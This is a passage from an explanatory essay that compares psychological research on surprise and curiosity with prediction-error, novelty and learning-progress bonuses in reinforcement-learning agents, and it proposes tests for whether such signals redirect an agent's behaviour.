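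The search for causes is easy to provoke. In another experiment, people rated a series of faces that ended with their own, which the experimenters had secretly photographed. Most said they had tried to explain it, and most either looked for the hidden camera or asked the experimenter about it. In other studies, people searched harder for causes when events were more unexpected, and how surprised they felt statistically accounted for the link.

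### The missing surprised face

Surprised people rarely show the textbook expression of raised eyebrows, wide eyes and an open mouth. In repetition-change experiments, only about 10% show any part of it. About 30% do when they hear very surprising quiz answers, or when they open the laboratory door and find a strange room where there had been a corridor. Reisenzein and colleagues report that neither weak surprise nor deliberate suppression explains these low rates. The finding counts against theories that define basic emotions by their facial expressions, but not against the parts of the model that concern interruption and attention.

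Bodily changes are more regular. In *On the physiology of interruption after unexpectedness*, Noordewier, Scheepers and colleagues (2021) found in four experiments that surprise lowered heart rate, whether the event was positive, neutral or negative. Blood pressure rose in the experiment that measured it. When the event was repeated, heart rate returned to normal but blood pressure stayed high. They had expected something like the freezing that follows a threat, but found no effect on body movement. Researchers disagree about whether heart rate and sweating respond to unexpectedness or simply to a change in what people see.

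People's reports of surprise depend on when someone asks them. In Schützwohl's first experiment, ratings of surprise did not increase with the length of the uniform series. When he asked immediately, before any other question, the ratings were 5.4 out of 8 after a long series and 3.6 after a short one. Noordewier (2016), in *The dynamics of surprise and curiosity*, argues that surprise is the brief interrupted state before a person has made sense of the event, and that most questionnaires measure what comes afterwards. So the best evidence that surprise redirects people comes from the first second or so of behaviour, which researchers can also measure in an agent.

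### Emotion as interrupt and broadcast

The idea that emotions interrupt is older than the model, and Simon (1967) arrived at it by thinking about computers. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* treated the nervous system as a serial processor, which works on one thing at a time. To serve a creature with many needs in a world of unpredictable threats and opportunities, the processor needs a way to end work on a goal, so that no goal occupies it forever, and a way to interrupt the current goal when something urgent comes up. Simon pointed out that the interruption mechanism has the properties people usually attribute to emotion.

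Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, also proposed how the interruption spreads. They describe the mind as a collection of partly independent processors that communicate through two kinds of signal. Propositional signals have an internal structure that represents something, as a sentence does, while emotion signals lack this structure and act more like hormones. They spread through the whole system, switch some processors on and others off, and hold the system in a particular mode. For example, when someone watching television alone in a house hears a door open, the signal puts her perception, body and readiness to act into a state of alarm together, without her first reasoning that she should be careful.

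Oatley and Johnson-Laird leave surprise off their list of basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger and disgust). They suggest that surprise may be an aspect of many emotions, marking the abrupt switch into one of these five. Meyer, Reisenzein and Schützwohl borrow the idea of a signal without internal structure but give surprise its own signal.

By this standard, a prediction-error bonus has the right form, because it is a number that can be larger or smaller and represents nothing about the ball. But its influence is too narrow, since in the standard design only the learning rule uses it.

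In people, the evidence for the broadcast is thinner than the evidence for interruption. People seem to use their feeling of surprise when they judge afterward how predictable an event was, and when they guess what facial expression they made. That suggests that more than one mental process has access to the feeling. But people also report more surprise when a harder parallel task makes the interruption more noticeable, so they may infer part of their surprise from having been interrupted.

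### Noradrenaline and the network reset

One candidate for the broadcast in the brain is the locus coeruleus, a cluster of fewer than 100,000 neurons in the human brainstem. It supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline, a chemical that changes how other neurons respond. It responds briefly to surprising events, and its fibres reach most of the brain. According to the network reset hypothesis, the release of noradrenaline lets networks elsewhere in the brain reorganise quickly, so that a person can drop an outdated picture of the situation.

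The main rival is the adaptive gain theory, which *From pupil to the brain* presents alongside it. In this theory, short bursts of activity from the locus coeruleus help a person carry out decisions in the current task, while sustained higher activity accompanies leaving the task and trying something else. A burst would then support what a person is already doing rather than replace it.

Researchers usually study this in people by measuring the pupil, which widens when the locus coeruleus is active. Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, also recorded the brain's electrical activity. On each trial, their 63 participants saw two coloured patches for a fifth of a second, reproduced both colours from memory and then predicted the next two. Participants knew which of two types of block they were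 in. In one, the typical colour stayed the same until it jumped to a new value, which happened on about 15% of trials. In the other, the typical colour drifted slowly, and about 15% of trials showed a random colour unrelated to what followed.

A person should change her predictions a lot after a surprising colour in the block with lasting jumps, but ignore it in the block with one-offs. All five predictions that Li and colleagues registered in advance held for both pupil size and an early electrical response over the front of the head. Both signals were larger when a colour probably marked a change in the situation. On trials with larger signals, participants' memory of the colour was less biased towards what they had predicted, and they learned more in the block with lasting jumps and less in the block with one-offs. After a one-off, the pupil widened a second time around the next prediction,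 as if the person were returning to her earlier view of the situation. People whose signals tracked the reduction in bias more strongly also showed a stronger link between signals and learning.

These are indirect measures, and the study did not block or boost noradrenaline, so it can't show that the signal caused the change in behaviour. The links remained after the researchers accounted for how likely each colour was to mark a real change, so the colours alone are less likely to explain them. *Pupillary response is associated with the reset and switching* also reports a very strong correlation between the pupil's response and the strength of interactions between brain networks.

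The most useful result for comparison with agents is that the same signal accompanied more learning in one setting and less in the other. An intrinsic reward, by contrast, is the same for a random one-off event as for the start of something new.

### Five questions for an agent

An agent can have something that works like surprise without having facial expressions, noradrenaline or feelings. The test is which of the agent's processes the signal changes.

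1. *Does the signal interrupt what is under way?* An agent passes if it is carrying out a sequence of actions, such as a ten-step walk to a door, and abandons it partway because the signal is high. An agent that chooses afresh at every step has no sequence to abandon, so there is nothing for the signal to interrupt.
2. *Does it shift perception towards the cause?* The agent might turn its camera towards the part of the scene it predicted badly, or process that part in more detail. A response to the colour magenta itself doesn't count.
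3. *Does it change what the agent remembers, or how fast it learns?* The signal might decide which moments the agent stores, or make it learn more from an event. Making the event more rewarding doesn't count. *Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise*, a modelling paper, gives surprise this kind of role, with a signal that adjusts learning and detects changes of rule.
4. *Does it change plans or goals before any weight update?* The woman decides to look for an open window as soon as she has seen the ball. An agent passes if it drops its target, or computes a new plan, with the weights it already has.
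5. *Can several subsystems read it?* This is the counterpart of the broadcast. The policy, the perception system, the memory and the planner could each take the signal as an input. An ordinary bonus has only one reader.

A signal redirects the whole agent only if it is responsible for a yes to more than one of these questions. Reading the code can rule out some effects, because a signal can't affect a process it never reaches. But a connection in the code doesn't guarantee an effect, because a policy can learn to ignore a signal it receives.

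### The removal test

The removal test checks for an effect directly: stop the agent learning, take the signal away, and see whether its behaviour changes. To run it, an experimenter would:

1. Freeze all the weights, but leave the recurrent state and any memory store running, since the agent uses those to act.
2. Put the agent in a situation that produces a strong signal, and record what it does.
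3. Run the same situation again from the same starting point, with the same random numbers, but replace the signal with a constant. The observations have to stay the same, so that the agent still sees the ball.
4. Compare the two runs for differences in actions, camera movements, stored memories and plans.

The constant should be a typical value of the signal, which may not be zero. If the policy takes the signal as an input and has never received a zero, it may behave oddly just because the input is new, which shows little about surprise.

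Take a schematic agent whose policy never receives its bonus. At step $t$ it computes a state $s_t$ from its previous state, its previous action and the new observation $x_t$, and then picks an action:

$$s_t = f_\theta(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The agent also adds a prediction-error bonus to its task reward, but the bonus is in neither equation. When $\theta$ is frozen, the bonus cannot affect the actions, so the actions are identical in both runs, however large the error was.

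For example, suppose the agent can approach the ball or walk away, and gives each option a score of 0, so the probability of approaching is 50%. It approaches, predicts the ball badly, and earns an intrinsic reward of 4. There is no task reward, so with a bonus weight of 0.5 the total reward is 2. A standard policy-gradient update with a step size of 0.1 raises the score for approaching by $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ and lowers the score for walking away by the same amount. The scores now differ by 0.2, so the probability of approaching rises to $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or about 55%.

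| Probability of approaching next time | Bonus present | Bonus removed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on | 55% | 50% |
| Learning stopped | 50% | 50% |

The bonus changes the result in the first row but not in the second, which makes it a local bonus. If the policy took the signal as an input, the two figures in the second row could differ.

### Where the test misleads

A frozen agent can still look curious. If the update above happens many times, the probability of approaching might climb to 90%. If the agent is then frozen and the bonus removed, it still approaches 90% of the time. It may also approach a ball of a colour it has never seen, if its weights now favour anything that stands out from bare floor. The bonus caused this habit but no longer affects the behaviour. Similarly, a person who once found a scorpion in her boot may shake out her boots for years without being surprised each morning.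 So if behaviour stays the same when the bonus is removed, that doesn't show the bonus never mattered, nor does novelty-seeking in a frozen agent show that a signal is currently at work.

Events that are unexpected but don't look unusual help separate surprise from a habit of approaching new-looking things. For example, people are surprised when a change that the experimenter has announced fails to happen. Nothing new appears on the screen in such a trial, so nothing triggers the habit.

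The test also can't detect an effect on the speed of learning, because it stops the learning. To answer that half of the third question, the experimenter has to let the agent learn, keep the bonus in the reward, and remove only the signal's influence on the size or choice of updates.

Another limitation is that the test removes only the signal that the designers computed. A recurrent network trained to act in a changing world may develop its own internal marker for unexpected events, which would remain after the bonus was removed. A negative result therefore applies only to the bonus, not to the whole agent. A positive result can also mean little, because feeding the error to the policy as one extra input could be enough to change an action without changing perception, memory or planning.

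## Surprise and forward-model prediction error

The psychological accounts of surprise start from a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. Prediction error is also a mismatch, but there are many ways to measure one. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) analyses 18 of them. It begins with the example of someone who opens the curtains on fresh snow after a forecast of sun. She could be surprised because her prediction was wrong, or because she now has to trust the forecast less. These two explanations lead to different formulas, and some of the formulas suit human surprise better than others.

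### Four ways to score one event

Suppose a voter gives three election candidates chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third one wins. Improbability is one minus the probability of what happened, or 0.9. The contrast model compares the winner with the favourite and gives $\log_2(1 + 0.7 - 0.1) = 0.68$. Shannon surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability, $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.32$ bits, where one bit is the surprisal of a fair coin toss. Squared error, the usual choice in curious agents, compares the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with the result (0, 0, 1) and gives 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34.

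| Winner | Improbability | Contrast model | Surprisal (bits) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.7) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Second (0.2) | 0.8 | 0.58 | 2.32 | 1.14 |
| Third (0.1) | 0.9 | 0.68 | 3.32 | 1.34 |

Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures of surprise indistinguishable if one always rises with the other, because then no experiment that relates them to, say, pupil size can tell them apart. Improbability and surprisal are always indistinguishable. Squared error is indistinguishable from them only under extra assumptions, for instance that every prediction has the same bell-shaped spread. If one thermometer is accurate to within a degree and another to within ten, a five-degree miss produces the same squared error for both but is far more surprising from the first.

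The contrast model differs from the others when there is no favourite. If three candidates each have a one in three chance of winning, any winner has an improbability of 0.67 and a surprisal of 1.58 bits, but a contrast score of zero.

### Surprisal and change in belief

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs before and after it. Its size depends not only on the probabilities the observer assigns to outcomes but also on how many observations they are based on. If three outcomes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a rare outcome will shift these noticeably when they are based on ten past observations, but hardly at all when they are based on ten thousand.

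Take a woman tossing a coin that she knows to be fair. Every toss has a surprisal of 1 bit, and no toss changes what she believes about the coin, so its Bayesian surprise is zero. Now give her a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both equally likely as far as she knows. It lands heads. She gave heads a 50% chance, so the surprisal is again 1 bit, but she should now be 90% sure that the coin favours heads. The Bayesian surprise is

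$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.74 \text{ bits}$$

The separation depends on which beliefs the formula is applied to. She also had a belief about this toss, which went from 50–50 to certainty. For that belief, the formula gives exactly the surprisal, 1 bit, if the divergence is taken from the new belief to the old, as some authors prefer. So surprisal measures a change in belief about a single event, while Bayesian surprise, as people usually compute it, measures a change in belief about how the world works.

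A very improbable event can also teach an observer nothing. *Novelty or Surprise?* describes an observer with two models of the world, both of which make the observation unlikely. The surprisal is high, but the observation does not help the observer choose between the models. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) criticizes both surprisal and Bayesian surprise, arguing that surprisal measures improbability rather than knowledge gained and that Bayesian surprise becomes less responsive as beliefs become firmer.

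Bayes Factor surprise deals with hardened beliefs directly. It is the probability of the observation if the world had just changed, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. In the election example, suppose that after a change all three outcomes would be equally likely. The ratio is then 0.33/0.1 = 3.3 for the third outcome and 0.33/0.7 = 0.48 for the first. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner should use this ratio to decide how far to start from scratch. If the world changes on 10% of steps, starting from scratch gets a weight of 27% after the third outcome and 5% after the first. Of the measures, this is the closest in form to the human signal that Li and colleagues tracked through the pupil, which was larger when a colour probably marked a real change.

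### What fits people's ratings

Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso (2004), in *Modeling Forms of Surprise in Artificial Agents*, compared several formulas for surprise with human judgments. Ten participants read 20 short scenarios about elections and sports games with two to four possible outcomes. They estimated the probability of each outcome and rated how surprised they would be at the one that occurred. Programs then calculated surprise from each participant's probabilities. The average correlation with the ratings was 0.98 for the contrast model and 0.81 for improbability. Improbability was mainly inaccurate for favourites. It predicts a fair amount of surprise when a candidate with a 55% chance wins, but participants reported none.

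The study was small and used imagined events. Macedo and colleagues added the logarithm to the contrast formula because the ratings suggested it, so the ratings aren't an independent test of that version. The version without the logarithm, though, reached a correlation of 0.97. They left out surprisal because it has no upper limit and their ratings did, but a correlation doesn't need the two ranges to match.

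Reisenzein and colleagues think that improbability explains surprise well when a person considers only two outcomes, such as a right or wrong quiz answer, and that the contrast model is better when there are more. They also report that people who know the odds of a lottery are more surprised by its rarer results. This is hard to explain with Bayesian surprise about the lottery, which should be zero when the odds are known. People may not fully believe the odds they are given, but the simpler explanation is that they can be surprised without revising any general belief.

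Bayesian surprise predicts eye movements better than surprisal (Shannon information) does. *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* reports Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi's finding that people's gaze goes to areas with high Shannon information, but goes most strongly to those that change their beliefs most. Surprisal did better with sounds in *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, where its average predicted well how unpredictable people rated a sequence overall. Bayesian surprise predicted these ratings much worse, even though the two measures rose and fell almost together within a sequence.

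Felt surprise, gaze and rated unpredictability are different things, so these results don't show which computational measure of surprise is best. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) noted that little was known about how such models perform with human users. A year earlier, Reisenzein and colleagues knew of no study that had tested Bayesian surprise against ratings of felt surprise. A useful experiment would have the same people rate their surprise at events on which the measures disagree, such as tosses of the known coin and the unknown one. None of the studies above tested squared error in a neural network's learned features, which many curious agents compute.

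### From prediction error to reward

The idea of paying an agent for its own errors goes back to Schmidhuber in 1991. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write his proposal as

$$r_t = \lVert \theta_t(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

where $\theta_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the world model's prediction of the next state and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that followed. In another paper of the same year he suggested rewarding the fall in error instead, which is the idea behind learning progress.

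If the states are camera images, most of the error may come from things that don't matter, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures the error in learned features instead of pixels. It has three parts:

1. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$.
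2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess pushes the encoder to keep whatever the agent's actions affect, and gives it no reason to keep anything else.
3. A forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, does so here in features. Its error is the bonus, $r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$, where $\hat\phi$ is the prediction and $\eta$ sets the scale.

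Real features are usually hundreds of numbers with no clear meaning. Suppose there are only two: the distance to the wall ahead, in steps, and whether something is blocking the way (1) or not (0). The agent's features are (5, 0) and it steps forward. The forward model predicts (4, 0). But a heavy ball is in the way, so the agent doesn't move, and the new features are (5, 1). The squared error is $(5-4)^2 + (1-0)^2 = 2$, so with $\eta = 1$ the bonus is 1. After a number of collisions, the forward model predicts (4.8, 0.9). The squared error is now 0.05 and the bonus 0.025, so the agent earns almost nothing for bumping into the ball again.

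The inverse model can predict the action "forward" without information about the ball's colour. The encoder may therefore drop the colour, and the agent would then get no more reward for seeing a magenta ball than a grey one. Human surprise is broader, since a crash in the next room surprises people even though they did nothing to cause it.

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to reward the divergence between the world's true transition probabilities and those predicted by the agent's model, which would fall to zero once the model was right. Because an agent doesn't know the true probabilities, they used surprisal instead, which on average equals that divergence plus the randomness of the world itself. With a fair coin and a perfect model, the divergence is zero but the bonus is still 1 bit per toss.

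They tested the bonus on simulated control tasks that give a reward only after the agent has done something difficult, such as swinging up a pole. The learning algorithm had a median score of zero on every task without a bonus and did well on all of them with the surprisal bonus. A bonus from a model that never learned failed on most tasks, which suggests that the agent needed predictions that improve with experience, not just an arbitrary extra reward. The physics in these tasks was deterministic, though, so the extra term could do little harm.

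### Where the error goes in a Dreamer-type agent

ICM adds a forward model to an agent that would otherwise lack one. In a Dreamer-type agent, the world model is central, and prediction error can have three effects.

**Training loss.** Suppose the image code were a single choice among three options. The prior, which is the model's prediction, is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the posterior, which the encoder computes once the image has arrived, is (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The divergence from posterior to prior is 2.56 bits, or 1.78 nats. This is above the threshold of 1 nat, so training would reduce it. The divergence is a kind of Bayesian surprise about the state of the scene, not about how the world works.

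**Correction of the state.** The posterior feeds directly into the state the actor uses to choose actions and into the next recurrent state, so it takes effect without changing the weights.

The exploration actor learns from simulated runs, which have no real images to compare with the model's predictions. The agent therefore can't compute a true prediction error there and needs a substitute as its exploration bonus, such as the disagreement among an ensemble's predictions.

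Only the state correction can affect the very next action. It gives the policy information about what has changed, but no separate signal that a prediction has failed. The term "correction" is slightly misleading, because the encoder computes the posterior from the recurrent state and the image, without using the prior. An experimenter could freeze the agent, delete the network that produces the prior, and get exactly the same actions.

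This may be only belief revision, not surprise. People often revise beliefs without surprise, for instance when they look at a clock and find that it is 3:42 and not 3:40. In the cognitive-evolutionary model, surprise signals that new information conflicts with old beliefs, and most of the revision comes afterward. Reisenzein and colleagues add that even if some updating happens first, the old belief has to remain until it has been compared with the new information. A Dreamer agent that is only acting makes no such comparison. It also has no threshold for surprise, and processes expected and unexpected images in the same way.

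An agent has a surprise signal if something inside it responds to the size of the mismatch between what it predicted and what it observed. If surprise is defined as the size of a change in belief, an agent whose state changes a lot is surprised by definition, but that only gives an outside observer something to measure. Similarly, anyone can work out a car's deceleration when it brakes hard, but the airbag goes off only if the car has a sensor that responds to the deceleration.

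A trained actor might develop such a sensor by itself, since it receives both the recurrent state, from which the prior can be computed, and the code for the new image. But it gets little practice during training. Only the starting state of each simulated run comes from a real image. The world model samples every later state from its own predictions, so those states can rarely be very unexpected.

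### The noisy television

A well-known weakness of rewarding prediction error is that random television static stays unpredictable, so an agent can keep earning reward by watching it. Burda, Pathak and others tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. With the television there, agents with a prediction-error bonus took far longer to learn to reach the goal, although some eventually did. ICM-style features did not prevent this, probably because a change of picture shows which action the agent took, so the picture is useful to the inverse model.

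Bhaskara and Wang built a simpler version to measure the damage. Their world is a 30 by 30 grid, and each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Patterns in the left half are fixed, so a model can learn them, while patterns in the right half are random on every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the border and explores for 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then measured how well its world model predicted the learnable half, over five runs.

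The agent with Schmidhuber's original reward ended with an average error of 7.11. Predicting a value halfway between black and white for every pixel would give an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 = 7.07$, so the agent's model had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half from its exploration. The agent had stopped visiting that half within the first few thousand steps. An agent that moved at random had an average error of 2.35. Random movement works unusually well here because the grid has no obstacles, but this is still a bad result for the curiosity reward.

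To fix this, Bhaskara and Wang subtract the part of the error that will never go away. A second network learns how much error tends to remain on each cell after training, and the agent's reward is only the error above that level. This agent ended with an error of 1.86 and spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps on the learnable side. They have tested the method only on this grid.

*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes Itti and Baldi's "snow-screen paradox", in which a screen of random pixels greatly surprises a viewer when it appears, but the surprise soon fades. For 200 random black or white pixels, the surprisal is 200 bits for every frame, however long the viewer watches. Bayesian surprise is high only at the start, because once the viewer concludes that the screen is showing static, further frames don't change that belief.

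An experiment in *Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise* shows something similar with ratings. Participants watched a series of images, each followed by one of two others with equal probability, and rated their surprise with a slider. For 25 of them, the rule stayed the same for 200 images. Their reported surprise slowly fell after the first few images, even though the surprisal stayed at 1 bit for anyone who had learned the rule. For the other 60, the rule changed after 150 images, and reported surprise rose sharply. Boredom with the slider might explain some of the decline, but it wouldn't explain the rise after the rule changed.

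Human surprise seems to habituate both because people learn to predict what is predictable and because they learn that the rest is random. An agent with a plain prediction-error bonus does only the first kind of learning.

The contrast formula partly solves the problem of agents being attracted to noise. Macedo (2009), *Artificial Surprise*, describes an agent that explores a simulated town and calculates how surprised it should expect to be by the function of each building it could visit. If a building has three possible functions with chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected contrast surprise is $0.2 \times 0.58 + 0.1 \times 0.68 = 0.18$. If the chances are equal, it is zero. Pure static, with every pixel equally likely to be black or white, would therefore not attract this agent. But a building it knew nothing about would not attract it either, if it expressed its ignorance as equal chances,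 even though a curious agent ought to visit that building.

### Agents that avoid surprise

Agents can also learn to avoid surprise. Glen Berseth and colleagues published an agent of this sort in 2021 called SMiRL, for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compare its reward with the opposite one:

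$$r^{\text{avoid}}_t = \log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1}), \qquad r^{\text{seek}}_t = -\log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$$

Here $p_{\theta_t}$ is a running estimate of how common each state has been so far in the episode. In a state with an estimated probability of 0.1, the avoider loses 2.3 points and the seeker gains 2.3. This surprisal is calculated from a record of past states without a forward model, and the estimate doesn't take the agent's last action into account.

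An agent that avoids surprise sometimes does nothing. In a maze where nothing else moved, the surprise-avoiding agent stood still, while the surprise-seeking agent explored and found the goal. But in a game where butterflies moved at random, the surprise-avoiding agent caught them, because each catch removed a source of change, while the surprise-seeking agent kept away from them. In Tetris, training an agent to avoid surprise worked better than training it on the game's own reward. A rising pile of blocks keeps producing new arrangements, so the agent has to keep clearing rows to keep the board familiar.

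Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses between the two rewards. Before each episode, a simple selection rule picks seeking or avoiding. The rule's score for the episode is the proportion by which the variety of states was above or below what an agent acting at random would meet. If random action produces a variety of 10 units, seeking produces 15 and avoiding 8, the scores are 0.5 and 0.2, and the rule comes to favour seeking. The agent settled on seeking in the mazes and on avoiding in Tetris and the large butterfly field. In the small field, where both strategies changed the variety about equally, it settled on seeking and so avoided the butterflies. In some Atari-style games, such as Space Invaders, control over variety had little to do with scoring points.

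These agents bear on the dispute about valence. The same quantity is a reward or a punishment depending on a minus sign, and in the adaptive agent the sign can change from one episode to the next. This fits the two-process account of human surprise, except that in people the second process evaluates the event, whereas in these agents the sign applies to surprise itself, whatever the event. Surprise in the avoiding agent is therefore closer than human surprise to meeting Ortony's requirement that an emotion be good or bad in itself. Reisenzein and colleagues found no convincing evidence that a failed prediction always feels bad to people, and they would treat a bad feeling as an effect of surprise, not as part of it. But surprise in the avoiding agent meets Ortony's requirement only if a negative reward is bad *for the agent*, which a minus sign in a training objective doesn't establish.

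### Five questions for the plain bonus

An agent that uses its prediction error only for an ICM-type bonus is in the same position as the schematic agent in the removal test, because its policy doesn't receive the bonus as input. While the weights are frozen, the bonus can't interrupt an action, turn the camera or change a plan.

The signal also does not determine which moments the agent stores, and only the learning rule uses it. It is therefore a local bonus by all five criteria.

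The error does better than the bonus on one point, the speed of learning. A forward model learns more from a large error than from a small one, because training on squared error changes the weights roughly in proportion to the error. But this effect comes from the training loss and would continue with the bonus set to zero.

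## Curiosity and interest, novelty bonuses and learning progress

A prediction error comes after an event, but people are often curious before anything has happened. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, describes someone who has promised not to open a sealed envelope. Three days after it arrived, the envelope looks exactly the same, but the person's curiosity about its contents keeps growing. The envelope is no longer new and hasn't violated any expectation, so curiosity is neither surprise nor a reaction to novelty, although both can trigger it.

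Engineers have two candidates for artificial curiosity besides prediction error. A novelty bonus rewards an agent for unfamiliar observations, and a learning-progress bonus rewards it when its model's error falls. How closely either resembles human curiosity depends on what makes people curious.

### Wanting an answer and staying interested

Learning the answer to a question ends curiosity about it but tends to prolong interest in the subject. Someone curious about who won an election stops being curious on hearing the result, whereas someone interested in elections goes on to read about turnout. Many researchers use "curiosity" for both.

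A person's interests help determine which gaps in their knowledge bother them. Nagel cites Carruthers's example of a park visitor who likes wildlife, sees an animal she doesn't recognise moving in a tree, and goes closer out of curiosity. Someone without that interest might keep walking. Nagel doubts that this explains every case. Rhesus monkeys will work at a mechanical puzzle with six catches and levers until they can open it reliably, though they can see from the start that it holds no food. It's hard to name a long-standing interest that this serves.

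An agent's counterpart of curiosity would concern one missing fact and end when the agent learned it. A counterpart of interest would keep the agent at a source for as long as there were new facts to learn from it.

### What makes people curious

In a trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues (2009), which Nagel describes, most people were most curious when they were about half confident of their answer, and less curious when they were nearly sure or had no idea. Curiosity therefore doesn't simply increase with ignorance. Infants similarly look away from events that are either too predictable or too unpredictable.

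The low-confidence half of the curve is more informative, because any theory predicts little curiosity about a question one can already answer. Someone with no idea of the answer has the most to find out, yet is less curious than someone with a hunch. Perhaps a person with a hunch expects to make sense of the answer. Or perhaps people have hunches mostly about subjects that already interest them, which the curve alone can't rule out.

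People will also accept pain to settle a trivial uncertainty. Hsee and Ruan (2016) left participants in a room for four minutes, supposedly waiting for another study, with a box of 30 pens to click to pass the time. Ten pens with red stickers always gave a mild electric shock, ten with green stickers never did, and ten with yellow stickers were a mixture. On average, people clicked 4.16 yellow pens, more than the green (1.69) and red (1.03) pens combined. People varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.67 for yellow pens. Nagel points out that anyone who only wanted variety could have got it by choosing between red and green pens.

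These findings don't separate several possible causes of curiosity. A pen with an uncertain outcome might surprise people, and it also gives them something to learn. To separate the causes, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, in *Quantifying Curiosity*, told 101 adults that they were supervising miners at two mines. Each dig produced gold or rocks, but a bandit stole the gold on 30% of digs. After each of 50 outcomes, participants rated from 0 to 100 how curious they were about whether the bandit had come.

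Suppose a participant has worked out that one mine contains gold 30% of the time. Because the bandit stays away on only 70% of digs, gold will arrive on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of them. Gold is therefore surprising, but it shows that the bandit stayed away, which leaves no uncertainty about the cause. Rocks are unsurprising, but the chance that the bandit caused them is 0.3/0.79, or 38%, which leaves 0.96 bits of uncertainty. Gold should produce more curiosity if people are curious when they are surprised, whereas rocks should produce more if people are curious when they expect to learn.

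Expected learning explained curiosity much better. How much a participant could expect to learn about the mine from an answer explained 31% of the variation in curiosity, and how much there was to learn about the bandit explained 16%. Surprise explained between almost nothing and 15%, depending on whether the calculation took the bandit into account. The two learning measures together explained 32.5%, and adding surprise and uncertainty about the mine raised this only to 33%. In a second experiment with 99 adults, these last two figures were 30% and 31%.

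The design favours this result to some extent, because participants could report curiosity about only one thing. Someone surprised by gold may have become curious about the mine but had no way to report it. The study also can't separate expecting to learn about the bandit from being uncertain about him, because an answer would remove all the uncertainty, which makes the two quantities equal.

The same researchers adapted the game for children in *Developmental Change in What Elicits Curiosity* (Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, 2021). Fifty-five children aged five to nine and 55 adults played with two candy machines. A squirrel interfered on a third of turns, always adding candy for some players and always taking it away for others. Players chose one of four pictures of a raised hand to show how much they wanted to know whether the squirrel had interfered. Adults' curiosity followed expected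 learning almost exclusively. The link was about half as strong in children, whose curiosity also rose with their uncertainty about the machine. With uncertainty and expected learning held constant, children were more curious after less surprising outcomes. Liquin and colleagues suggest that children may like a chance to confirm what they already think.

A candy machine that dispenses candy unexpectedly is only a mild surprise, however. For *Goldilocks Pattern of Learning after Observing Unexpected Physical Events*, Cao, Liu and Feigenson (2025) created stronger surprises by showing 243 students videos of an object rolling down a ramp and behind a screen towards a wall. When the screen lifted, the object was either resting against the wall, as expected, or had done up to three impossible things at once, such as passing through the wall, changing colour and floating. Ratings of surprise rose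 with each added violation. The students also typed explanations of some of the videos, and the number and quality of these explanations were highest after a single violation.

In two other experiments, with 108 and 320 students, Cao and colleagues taught students an invented verb for what the object had done. Students remembered the verb best after two violations. The evidence for this peak is weak, because the key comparisons only just reached statistical significance and the overall test in the first experiment narrowly missed it. Learning and explaining also peaked at different numbers of violations, and different people took part in each experiment. The explanation task measured how well people could explain an event, which isn't quite the same as how much they wanted to explain it. The coders also didn't count "magic" or video editing as explanations, although these are sensible answers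 for a ball that floats, changes colour and passes through a wall.

Even so, the finding separates surprise from the effort to understand that follows it, and it fits the game studies. Surprise grows with the size of the violation, while the effort seems to depend on whether there is anything to gain from it. Lewry, Gorucu and colleagues, in *Minimally counterintuitive stimuli trigger greater curiosity than merely improbable stimuli*, also found that improbability alone isn't the best trigger of curiosity.

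### A bonus for unfamiliar observations

Random network distillation, the best-known novelty bonus, works as follows:

1. A target network with random weights turns each image into a short list of numbers. Nobody ever trains it, so the same image always produces the same list.
2. A predictor network tries to produce the same list from the same image. It trains on the images that the agent meets.
3. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists, $r^i_t = \lVert \hat f_\theta(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$, where $f$ is the target, $\hat f_\theta$ is the predictor and $x_{t+1}$ is the new image.

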